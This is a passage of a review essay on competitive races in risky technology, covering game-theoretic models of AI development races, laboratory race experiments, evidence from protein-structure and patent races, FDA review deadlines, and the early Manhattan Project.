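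The technology would have to be worth 121 in the first case and 1,121 in the second to justify the risk, compared with a world in which nobody deploys it. Tan calls the range between the developers' threshold and this higher one the "suicide region". It widens as the potential disaster gets worse, because the higher threshold rises while the developers' stays the same. The probability of disaster does affect the developers' threshold, since a disaster also destroys the prize. If the technology has only a 50% chance of being safe, developers wait until it is worth 18.

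A developer that believes itself safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it gives its own technology a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 85%, deploying first reduces the expected loss from 150 to 100. That gain of 50 exceeds the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the technology were worth nothing. The worse the potential disaster, the larger the gain. Tan concludes that a limited accident, which many people hope would make developers more cautious, could speed up the race if each developer responded by trusting its rival less than itself.

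Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One is a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without safety certification. Only that developer bears this loss, so it does not cancel out. Giving the loser a share of the prize also works, but the share has to be large. In the example with a loss of 1,000, the loser would have to get about 48% of the prize for developers to wait until deployment was good for the two of them together.

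### The rival's expected response

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two players also share the loss, but a large enough loss can restrain them. Each player is a country that chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets more than the second. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, it is more likely to be first. If either accelerates, both share a loss once AGI arrives.

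Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of coming first. The expected payoffs are then:

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 74 for that country, 26 for the other | 44 for that country, −4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

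If a country expects its rival to accelerate, it gains 24 by doing the same, whether the shared harm is 10 or 40. The harm cancels out, as in Tan's argument, because the rival will cause it anyway. If the country expects its rival to hold back, its own acceleration would cause the harm, so accelerating gains it 14 when the harm is 10 and loses it 16 when the harm is 40. With the greater harm, restraint is stable as long as each country expects it of the other.

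The disagreement is therefore mostly about how the rival will behave. Tan explicitly assumes that the rival will continue. In Tan's comparison of the two models, Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race, when countries can still choose whether to start one, while Tan describes a race already under way. But the firms in *Racing to Ruin* are also in a race, and they stop because each can see the other stop and respond. So for the loss to cancel out, it is not enough that a race has started; the developer must also believe that its rival would continue whatever the developer did.

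In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at virtually everything) a trust dilemma for similar reasons. They argue that states that want to survive would rather cooperate, provided they can rely on each other. The AI leaders whose remarks prompted Fudenberg and Koh's papers likewise said they would slow down if their rivals did. Tan considers the acceleration of AI development in the United States and China in 2024 and 2025 consistent with the cancellation. But it is equally consistent with two countries that distrust each other or think the danger is small, so it is weak evidence for choosing between the models.

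The models also differ over whether a developer that holds back reduces the danger when its rival doesn't. In Tan's basic model it doesn't, because the technology is equally likely to be unsafe whoever deploys it. Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country is enough to cause the full harm, but acknowledge that their results could change if a second accelerating country added to it.

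In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the danger depends on the winner's precautions. States either race, with a 15% risk of disaster if they win, or pause to maximise safety. A state that pauses might still win, and would then do so safely, so it can prevent a disaster even if it pauses alone. When two states are level and the loser gets nothing, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses even if the other races. Between those figures, a state pauses only if it trusts the other to do so.

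When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races. If the leader would have an 80% chance of winning at equal effort, and a disaster would be three times as bad as winning would be good, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard races even when it can clearly see this restraint, because cutting corners gives it a chance to overtake.

The number of developers matters as well. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for firms once their number passes a critical point, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three, explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is close to Tan's reasoning, but restraint can still be useful in this model, because if one firm can convincingly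 commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too.

### What a nearer breakthrough would change

Abraham and colleagues are the only modellers here who include anything like a forecast. In a repeated version of their game, AGI has the same chance of arriving in every round, and until it does, the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. A nearer breakthrough means a higher chance per round. Each country keeps to one pace until AGI arrives.

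Suppose the shared cost is 10, so a country that accelerates alone gains 14 if AGI arrives. Suppose also that it loses 2 in each round when AGI does not arrive, perhaps because it neglects products it could have sold. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, a country that accelerates alone loses 0.4 a round on average, and both countries can hold back. If the chance is 20%, it gains 1.2 a round on average, and restraint breaks down.

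Now suppose the shared cost is 40, so a country that accelerates alone loses 16 if AGI arrives. Suppose also that it earns an extra 2 in each round when AGI does not arrive. If the chance of arrival is 10%, the country gains 0.2 a round on average by accelerating. If the chance is 20%, it loses 1.6 a round on average, so it holds back if its rival does.

Expecting AGI sooner makes countries less careful if the shared loss from a disaster is smaller than the expected gain from getting ahead, and more careful if it is larger. Abraham and colleagues list a low chance of early arrival among the conditions that help cooperation, but their formula supports this only in the first case. In the second, countries are tempted to accelerate when AGI seems distant, because they can collect the ordinary returns and probably won't face the disaster soon.

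In the other models, a shorter forecast can affect when developers stop only by changing something else, most obviously the hazard rate. Steps close to the breakthrough may be more dangerous than earlier ones. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a higher hazard rate makes firms more willing to stop, as long as stopping removes the danger.

A near breakthrough may also make the prize look larger. If each firm's own progress becomes more profitable, so that *a* rises from 0.2 to 0.24 in the pacing model with *g* at 0.5, the hazard rate needed for pacing rises from 0.05 to 0.07. But a larger prize can also make falling behind more harmful. If *b* rises from 0.1 to 0.15 instead, the hazard rate needed for pacing falls to 0.025, because each firm gains more from the other's restraint. Racing is still an equilibrium up to a rate of 0.10, so fiercer rivalry makes an agreement more valuable to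 firms without making them more likely to reach one.

Less time for safety work pushes firms towards racing. Suppose safety research moves at half the speed of development and the hazard rate is 0.06, which is just high enough to make pacing an equilibrium. A sudden advance raises the hazard rate to 0.07 but leaves safety research moving at only a fifth of development speed. Pacing now needs a hazard rate of 0.08, so it is no longer an equilibrium, even though the technology has become more dangerous. If the hazard rate had risen to 0.09, pacing would still be an equilibrium. If the advance also left the frontier several years ahead of safety research, the firms might refuse to pause at either rate.

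Greater certainty that the technology can work may encourage racing too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause between evenly matched states is stable only if a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Doubling the uncertainty in the model lowers that threshold to 0.8. They describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations it determines how much the contest depends on luck instead of capability and speed. Expecting a breakthrough soon could reduce both kinds of uncertainty, but it need not. Two states could be certain that superintelligence was a year away and still have no idea which of them would reach it first.

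Being able to see how close a rival is to the breakthrough may not help. Tan argues that reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure early in a race, because a leader that knows its rival is years behind can take the time to test. Near the end, a laggard could see from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and it might deploy an unsafe system first. Tan makes this argument in words, since the equations compare payoffs at a single moment. The argument is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms stop more readily when they can see each other stop, because a laggard gains nothing by waiting if it can see how close its rival is but has no reason to think the rival would ever stop.

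## Laboratory experiments on races and on nearing a goal

Modellers have to assume how developers expect a rival to behave, whereas experimenters can let people race for money and watch what they do.

### How players respond to a rival

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the race model of Han and colleagues into a game. Each player, recruited online, ran one of two companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose between a move labelled Safe, which advanced their company 1 step, and one labelled Unsafe, which advanced it 1.5 steps. The player with more steps when the race ended won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

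Unsafe moves also earned slightly more in each round, but each one increased the winner's risk of losing all their points from the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on the version of the game, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that. The loser did not face this risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's choice among gambles in a separate task to predict how that player behaved in the race. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, players chose it 64% of the time. That difference is statistically significant, but 69% of the players in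 the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The size of the risk may have mattered so little partly because players could win by taking only a little of it. If a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the rival always plays Safe, a player who does the same gets half the prize and finishes with 59 points. A single Unsafe move is enough to win outright. Even in the 90% version, that move brings only a 10% risk of losing everything, so the player can expect about 99 points.

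The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs. The clearest was that players copied each other. After a rival's Unsafe move, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the analysis took into account. That would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65% to 70%. Some of this may be due to pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. In a regression that accounted for each pair's general level of Unsafe play, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the effect just missed statistical significance.

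The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by roughly a quarter to a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis included the player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again.

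Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to fear of falling behind. The scoring suggests a simpler explanation, since a player who expects to lose can collect the extra points from Unsafe moves without risk. In a real race, however, a laboratory that is behind can still have an accident.

The race in this game ended at random, so players did not know how close the end was and could not bring it sooner by moving faster. The experiment is therefore evidence about how players respond to a nearby rival, not to a nearby breakthrough. It is also evidence only about people, because language models that played the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had no common policy.

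### How players respond to a shorter distance

Sinda Kassab and Huan Xie varied the distance to the finish in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025). Their 94 players each ran ten races, with a new opponent each time. The first to reach 16 points of knowledge won a prize of 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could invest nothing, buy one point for 5 cents or buy two for 20 cents. If both players invested, each got an extra point. Half the races were long, with players starting on 0 to 4 points, and half were short, with players starting on 8 to 12.

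Players invested about 13% more per round in the short races than in the long ones (an average of 1.34 points compared with 1.19). In theory, the length of the race should have made no difference, because the best investment in this game depends only on the gap between the players.

The difference between short and long races was larger when the short races came first. In sessions that began with the short races, the averages were 1.30 for short races and 1.03 for long ones. In sessions that began with the long races, they were 1.38 and 1.35, and the difference was not significant. Players seem to have learned during a session, since those who were behind invested less in the second half, whichever kind of race came second. That would exaggerate the effect of distance when the short races came first and hide it when the long races did. If learning worked the same way in both orders, it cancels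 out in the overall average, and a modest effect of distance remains.

Players who were slightly behind also invested more than theory predicts. In theory, a player two points behind should give up, but players in that position made the maximum investment 61% of the time. This fell to 31% when they were four points behind.

The economist David Zizzo had found something similar in 2002, when he tested Harris and Vickers's model in the laboratory. Players who were tied invested more when they were nearer the end. But investment also rose with progress more generally, which the model did not explain. Each step forward in a race also brings the finish nearer, so it is hard to tell whether players were excited by the prize or encouraged by their own success. Starting some races halfway along, as Kassab and Xie did, helps to separate the two effects.

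Cooperation may also decline near the finish. In a 2005 experiment by Silipo, which Kassab and Xie summarise, players could do their research together or separately. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate at first than those who started with one ahead, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. If developers behave like this, they might agree to slow down most readily early in a race and be most likely to break that agreement near the end.

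In all three patent race experiments, however, going faster cost only money, as it did in the models they were based on. The results therefore cannot show whether people become careless when a prize is near.

### Competition and checking

Hurrying produced mistakes in a game described by Tiokhin and Derex (2019) in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*. They showed 260 students at Arizona State University grids of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue. Students uncovered tiles one at a time, at most one per second, and guessed the more common colour whenever they felt ready. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one cost 15 cents. Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others raced against the recorded performance of an earlier player, and got nothing for a grid if that player had already guessed it correctly.

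Students in a race uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid and were 7 percentage points less likely to be right. The journal approved the hypotheses and the analysis plan before the experiment began, so this is stronger evidence than a pattern researchers notice afterwards.

In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before they could uncover each tile, so they could beat a rival by working faster instead of by looking at less evidence. Those who raced did not solve the problems any faster, and they still uncovered 3.1 fewer tiles. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that guessing early may have taken less effort, and note that competition made people work harder in earlier experiments where hard work was the only way to win. A company would be acting similarly if it responded to a competitor by shortening its tests when it could have hired more testers.

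The penalty for a mistake in this game was small and fell only on the person who made it. Each grid was a separate problem, and Tiokhin and Derex suspect that people would be more careful if later problems depended on getting earlier ones right, as they often do in science. The experiment compared having a rival with having none, but did not vary how close the rival was or how much of the game remained.

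### Confidence before a test or a result

Psychologists have studied nearness more directly than economists, though mostly with exams and without competition. In a 1972 experiment by Nisan, people who were about to take a test were less confident than people who expected to take it in four weeks. Gilovich, Kerr and Medvec (1993), in *The effect of temporal perspective on subjective confidence*, also found that people lose confidence as a task approaches. *Mental Simulations, Affect, and Subjective Confidence* later reported that students' confidence fell between the first day of class and the day of their midterm exam, three and a half weeks later.

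Shepperd, Ouellette and Fernandez asked students to predict an exam score at four times, according to the University of Florida's *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst* (1996). A few weeks before the exam, the students predicted higher scores than they later got. Just after the exam, and again shortly before the results, their predictions were realistic. While the professor was calling out names and handing back the papers, they predicted lower scores than they had earned.

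The three psychologists also asked students in their second, third and final years to estimate the starting salary of their first job after graduation, at the beginning and end of the spring term. Only final-year students who were looking for a job straight away lowered their estimates, so the drop was not simply due to all students growing more pessimistic over the term. Shepperd's explanation is that people brace themselves because a bad result hurts less if they expected it.

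Developers who lose confidence in this way might test more, but they haven't necessarily learned anything about the danger. In *What, Me Worry?*, Savitsky, Medvec and colleagues (1998) found that part of the drop comes from people mistaking nervous excitement for doubt. Participants encouraged to blame this feeling on "subliminal noise" were more confident in their abilities. In *Mental Simulations*, students who had to imagine better outcomes a month before an exam were no more confident than students on exam day, although nothing about the exam had changed.

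The effect of losing confidence also depends on what a developer doubts. A laboratory director close to finishing a vaccine might order more trials if she begins to doubt that it is safe, or cancel some if she begins to doubt that she will finish first. The students predicted scores and salaries, but the psychologists did not measure whether doubt changed the students' behaviour. The final drop into pessimism came after the exam, when more caution could not have helped.

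### Carrying on with a project that is nearly finished

People can lose confidence in a project and still refuse to abandon it. Someone who has almost finished a project has usually spent most of the budget, so they may continue because they want to finish or because they don't want to waste the money already spent, which economists call the sunk-cost bias. Conlon and Garland (1993) compared the effects of telling people how complete a research project was and how much money it had used. People seemed to keep investing because of how complete the project was. *Too Close to Quit* (1998) replicated this with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced business students, and found no sign of the usual sunk-cost bias.

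Continuing can be sensible when little cost remains before the reward, which is the pure progress effect in models of patent races. It is more worrying when a developer continues despite clear signs that it should stop, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) still lists nearness to completion among the main causes that earlier researchers identified. It also cites two experiments from 2016, with 342 participants, in which nearness to completion increased escalation among people who are mainly motivated by gains.

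In their own experiments, Nickel and colleagues studied innovation managers who had to decide whether to continue a failing project. Managers who had earlier dropped a promising project expected to regret dropping another, and this expectation made those who were strongly motivated by gains more likely to continue. For the same reason, a company that shelved a product and then watched a competitor succeed with it might find it harder to pause again.

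The main weakness of the completion studies is that they measured what people said they would invest. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the usual sunk-cost bias when people answered questions about imaginary investments. When the investments were real, the bias reversed, and people were less likely to continue the more they had already put in. The study tested sunk costs, not completion, but it is a reason to doubt that intentions in an imaginary project predict what people do with their own money.

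Even if the effect is real, it is more relevant to pausing a project than to testing it. A manager who is unwilling to stop a project that is 90% complete might still spend another month testing it, as long as the tests could not end the project.

### Can students stand for laboratories and states?

The objection that the players were students seems the least serious. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's game were online recruits with an average age of 28, not students, and bank managers answered questions about unfinished projects much as graduate students did. Professional experience may matter more in a race, but the completion studies give no reason to assume that it makes people immune.

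The size and kind of the stakes matter more. Fernández Domingos and Han's players could earn a bonus of at most £5, and at worst they could lose part of it. The head of a company may have a fortune and a reputation to gain by winning, while strangers bear most of the risk. Nobody outside the game could be hurt in any of these studies, so the experiments cannot show how much developers care about harming others. Other researchers have run a survey experiment on working scientists, who at least have careers to lose.

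Laboratories and states are also organisations rather than single players. A company may have a safety team that can delay a release, and a state may have to answer to a parliament and allies. These groups could restrain a reckless leader or push a cautious one to hurry. A player in a 20-minute game has no time to build trust with a rival and cannot sign an agreement or ask for an inspection. The copying that Fernández Domingos and Han observed might therefore be weaker between companies that can talk to each other, or stronger between states that suspect each other of hiding their progress.

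The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over outside the laboratory at all, so these experiments don't show that an AI company with a competitor will be wrong 7 percentage points more often. The direction is more believable where the incentives are similar. The students in Tiokhin and Derex's experiment gathered less evidence when a rival could answer first, even though wrong answers cost them money, and it is hard to see why larger rewards for being first would remove that temptation.

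### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments both varied how near the breakthrough was and made going faster more dangerous. Kassab and Xie did only the first, while Fernández Domingos and Han made speed dangerous but hid the end of the race from participants. Their review of earlier work, as of July 2026, mentions no study that did both, and they note that few behavioural experiments of any kind let people gain speed in a repeated race by building up risk.

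This experiment would not be hard to run. The experimenter could keep the Safe and Unsafe moves, start both players level, and replace the random ending with a visible target, 6 steps away for some pairs and 30 for others. The risk rule would have to change, because risk currently depends on the share of moves that were Unsafe. In either race, two Unsafe moves are enough to beat a Safe rival by one round. If the maximum risk is 60%, those two moves would carry a 24% chance of ruin in the short race but only 4% in the long one. Giving each Unsafe move a fixed risk would remove this difference.

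Some pairs should also race for a prize that grows with the distance. If the prize is 100 points in both races, the short race yields far more points per round, and players might be responding to that instead of to the distance.

Some players should have no rival. If they became more careful as they neared the target, while players with a rival became less careful, that would suggest that competition, rather than nearness, makes people less careful. In other pairs, one player's accident could wipe out both players' winnings, as in the models with a shared disaster. Finally, the experimenter could hide the target and give some players a short forecast of the distance to it and others a long one, while keeping the true distance the same. Any difference in their conduct would then come from the forecast alone.

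## Field data from races for patents and scientific priority

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and two teams often pursue the same protein without knowing it. The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this field to find out whether competing to publish first makes scientists do worse work.

The data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and now holds well over 100,000. To solve a structure, a scientist usually grows a crystal of the protein, puts it in an X-ray beam and adjusts a model of the molecule until it fits the pattern of scattered X-rays. Growing a better crystal or adjusting the model for longer gives a more accurate structure. The scientist decides when the model is good enough, and every extra month gives a rival more time to publish first.

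### Potential, competition and quality

Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the paper about it within three years. They used only facts a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and how many papers had already discussed it. The prediction explains about 18% of the variation in citations, so it is a rough guide.

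They counted two teams as racing if the second had already deposited its version of the protein when the first team's became public. This definition includes only races in which both teams nearly finished.

The quality score combines three measures: how detailed the X-ray data is, how well the model predicts data that the scientist set aside while building it, and how much of the protein's chain bends at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks all three itself, so scientists cannot inflate their own scores. Few other fields have a comparable measure of quality.

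Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than proteins at the 10th, an increase of about 60%. Scientists also took over two months less to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure for the more promising proteins, compared with a typical 1.8 years for the less promising ones. The resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a structure that far below average is worse than about three-quarters of all structures.

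Difficulty seems to explain little of the gap in quality between structures of more and less promising proteins. Large molecules tend to get worse structures, but when Hill and Stein took size into account, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. The gap also doesn't seem to arise only because careless scientists are drawn to famous proteins. Individual laboratory heads did worse work on their more promising proteins than on their less promising ones, by about half a standard deviation.

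### Scientists with less reason to race

The best evidence that competition is the cause comes from structural-genomics groups. Governments fund these groups to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins, and they care less about being first. Only 19% of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with 83% of other scientists'. If promising proteins were harder to solve for some hidden reason, these groups should have had the same trouble with them, but they did not.

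The structural-genomics groups' structures also got worse as potential rose, but much less steeply. The two kinds of scientist did work of about equal quality on the least promising proteins, and the gap in quality grew with potential. Hill and Stein attribute the difference in slopes to competition. On that reading, competition made other scientists finish promising proteins more than four months faster and lowered the quality by 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this a conservative estimate, because the structural-genomics groups may have been competing a little too.

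The comparison also helps to separate the effect of having a close rival from that of being close to a breakthrough. All the scientists in the data on completion times already had X-ray results, so the structure was within reach for both kinds of scientist. Yet the structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others, so being close to a result did not by itself make them hurry. However, these scientists had chosen a different kind of job and may have been different kinds of people.

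The groups were also more than a year faster on average, mainly because they seldom stopped to write a paper, and their work was just as good. A study that measured caution only by time to release would have wrongly ranked them as more reckless.

Structures that were actually in a race were hardly any worse than the rest, but teams in this field work in secret, and scientists can only react to rivals they suspect they have. Hill and Stein therefore looked at human proteins, which are more likely to attract competitors because of their medical uses. Scientists finished these structures about two months sooner, and the quality was 0.2 standard deviations lower. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with structural-genomics groups, because it depends on the assumption that human proteins differ in quality only because of competition.

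### Telling scientists that they have a rival

Hill and Stein also controlled the belief directly in an experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some preliminary results. Half read that there was less than a 10% chance another team was working on something very similar, and half read that the chance was above 90%. The project was equally far along in both versions.

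Respondents without a likely rival said they would take 17 months to finish, and those with one said 11. Those with a rival also planned fewer checks before submitting the paper, scoring 3.4% lower on a list of six that included repeating key experiments and proofreading the manuscript. Their scores were between 5% and 10% lower on the two most substantial checks, repeating the key experiments and running additional ones.

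So the scientists planned to cut the time by about a third while dropping only a few checks. They may have meant to work longer hours or put other projects aside. They may also have meant to do the same checks less thoroughly, which yes, maybe and no answers would not show.

The result extends beyond proteins. In a survey of 8,237 researchers in ten fields, those told of a likely rival planned to finish sooner in every field and to do fewer checks in almost every field. Less than a tenth of the researchers contacted replied, and they described what they would do, which may be more careful than what they actually do. Still, their answers fit the pattern in the archived protein structures, which doesn't depend on what researchers say about themselves.

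### Fear of coming second

In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) estimated how much a team loses when a rival publishes first, or "scoops" it. They compared the winners and losers of 1,611 races. The losing papers got 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The losers still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations, whereas in many race models the loser gets nothing.

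They then asked structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project, and to guess how likely they were to be scooped before publication and how much they would lose if they were. The table compares the average guesses with what happened to real projects. The last column covers only the cases most like the imagined one, in which a top journal was involved and the rival published soon after the losing team deposited its structure.

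| | Scientists' guess | All projects | Most similar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing anyway | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Loss of citations | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Some of the gap in the first row may arise because the archive shows only rivals who solved nearly the same protein, while a scientist might also feel scooped by a paper with a similar idea. That difference cannot explain why scientists were so pessimistic about what happens after being scooped. Hill remarks in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) that scientists think the consequences are catastrophic when they probably aren't.

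The fear has some basis, though. Scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices who lost received 34% fewer. A postdoctoral researcher looking for a permanent job may be right to worry more than the first table of citations suggests.

In the model behind *Race to the Bottom*, scientists finish sooner if they think a rival is more likely or if second place is worth less. Both mistakes that scientists made in the survey would therefore make them hurry more than the facts warrant. Accurate information might make them hurry less, but none of these studies tested that. Some journals have instead tried to make second place worth more by promising to treat scooped papers like any others.

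Structural biologists once had a more direct solution. When a team announced that it had crystals of a protein, other teams usually let that team solve the structure without competing. This custom prevented rivalry at the stage when care mattered most, but it broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

### Do companies react to each other?

Companies have more money at stake than university laboratories, but they do not all race. For *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) obtained internal data on individual research programmes from ten large drug companies. If the companies were racing, each should have spent more on a type of drug when its rivals did.

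Cockburn and Henderson found little sign of this. Rival companies' spending was only weakly related after allowing for events that affected them all, such as a scientific advance that opened a new line of research. A company's own research also tended to go better when a rival's succeeded, which suggests that the companies were learning from each other's discoveries. In a winner-take-all race, a rival's success should instead leave less to find. The companies mostly seem to have followed their own plans. Cockburn and Henderson caution that strategic behaviour can take many forms, so weakly related spending does not rule it out.

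Makers of computer disk drives behaved more like competitors in a race. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms behind the leader were more likely to innovate than the leader was. Harris and Vickers's model predicts the opposite, that the leader tries harder. The pattern Lerner found was weaker where firms had less reason to watch each other, for example when they made drives for their own computers.

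The leader may have had more to lose from its own inventions. In a study of disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998, the economist Igami found that established firms had strong reasons to innovate before newcomers and could do so more cheaply, but were slow because a new drive would take sales from their old ones. This accounted for at least half of their delay relative to newcomers. A developer with a profitable product may therefore hold back for reasons other than caution.

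Patent records are better evidence of how common races are than of how firms behave in them. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, identified races by looking for pairs of applications filed at nearly the same time, where the examiner rejected part of the later one because the earlier one already covered it. They found that about 10% or 11% of patents were in such a race. The method misses any race in which one firm gave up early.

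Winners were 11% more likely than losers to do related research afterwards. But winning one race had no detectable effect on a firm's total research spending or profits, because large firms win and lose many races. Losers often received a patent too, on a narrower version of the invention. Since the US patent office normally keeps applications secret for 18 months, a firm could keep racing for more than a year after it had lost.

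Disk-drive firms that had fallen behind sped up, while drug companies mostly kept to their own plans. The patent study starts at the end of the race, so it can't show which response is more typical. None of the three studies measured precautions. A drug company could have moved people from safety tests to faster work without changing its total spending, and the spending figures would not show it.

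### A deadline without a rival

Since the 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration has had deadlines for deciding whether to approve new drugs. This is a rare case of a fixed date with no competitor, since no other agency is trying to make the decision first. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that approvals bunched in the two months before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in those months were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later.

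Officials at the agency disputed the data behind the study. The researchers corrected some errors but stood by their main conclusion. The finding is therefore suggestive at best. Reviewers may also have left difficult decisions until late.

Even if the study is right, it concerns regulators, who had not invented the drugs and would not profit from selling them. The regulators also had to answer for missing a deadline, whereas a laboratory that expects a breakthrough in March breaks no promise if it comes in June. The study is therefore more relevant to a company that has announced a release date than to one that merely believes its technology is nearly ready.

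### When later work cannot repair the damage

Most of the harm done by hurried protein work was temporary. Hill and Stein estimate that other scientists later improved the poor structures enough to close about three-quarters of the gap in quality. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Improving a structure was also expensive because it usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

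Someone can later make a better version of a poor structure in the archive, and a drug designer can look up a structure's quality before relying on it. But if an engineered pathogen escapes and starts an epidemic, a more careful experiment later cannot undo the deaths. The same degree of haste could therefore do far more harm in a dangerous field.

Rushing could also be less tempting for developers of risky technologies. A biologist who deposits a poor structure gets the credit and leaves others to correct it, whereas a developer may be harmed by a disaster it causes. The figure of 0.4 standard deviations therefore can't be used to estimate how much testing such a developer would skip.

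Whether competition also lowers quality among developers of risky technologies probably depends on what they think they can fix later. Hill and Stein expect it to do so where coming second brings a large loss and quality comes from steady work rather than lucky breakthroughs. Routine safety testing fits that description well. An AI company that can correct an ordinary software fault after release is in much the same position as the biologists, and might rush in the same way. The worry is that a developer will treat a dangerous flaw as something else to correct in the next version.

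## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American programme, with British and Canadian help, that produced the first atomic bombs in 1945. Its scientists knew from the start that their work could kill huge numbers of people. They left letters, minutes and memoirs, so we can follow what they expected each year. In 1939 they feared a German bomb without knowing whether any bomb would work. By the end of 1944 they were months from finishing their own, and a few of them knew that Germany was far from building one.

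### Fear before anyone had a forecast

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If splitting one atom released two neutrons, each could split another atom, and the number of atoms split would double at each step. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had just dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard kept his idea quiet anyway, and in 1936 he gave his patent to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret.

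In December 1938 Otto Hahn, a chemist in Berlin, discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Szilard, now in New York, guessed that others would soon think of a chain reaction too, and tried to persuade them not to publish. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) recounts Szilard's argument with the physicist Enrico Fermi. Both thought they were being conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down a dramatic possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. In March 1939 the two of them and Edward Teller put the matter to a vote, and Fermi, outvoted, agreed not to publish. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. A week after the team's second paper, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office.

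Szilard had more success later, when Fermi agreed not to publish his finding that graphite could slow neutrons enough to run a reactor, and Louis Turner held back a paper on what we now call plutonium. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water, but concedes that Soviet physicists published a correct figure for graphite in 1940 and that the Germans seem not to have noticed. The silence also alerted Soviet scientists, who realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb because well-known names had vanished from the journals.

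Szilard's restraint was meant to slow Germany down, and meanwhile he was trying to speed up his own side. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein prepared a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and it reached him in October. The letter led to little spending at first, though many people date the race from it. The American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

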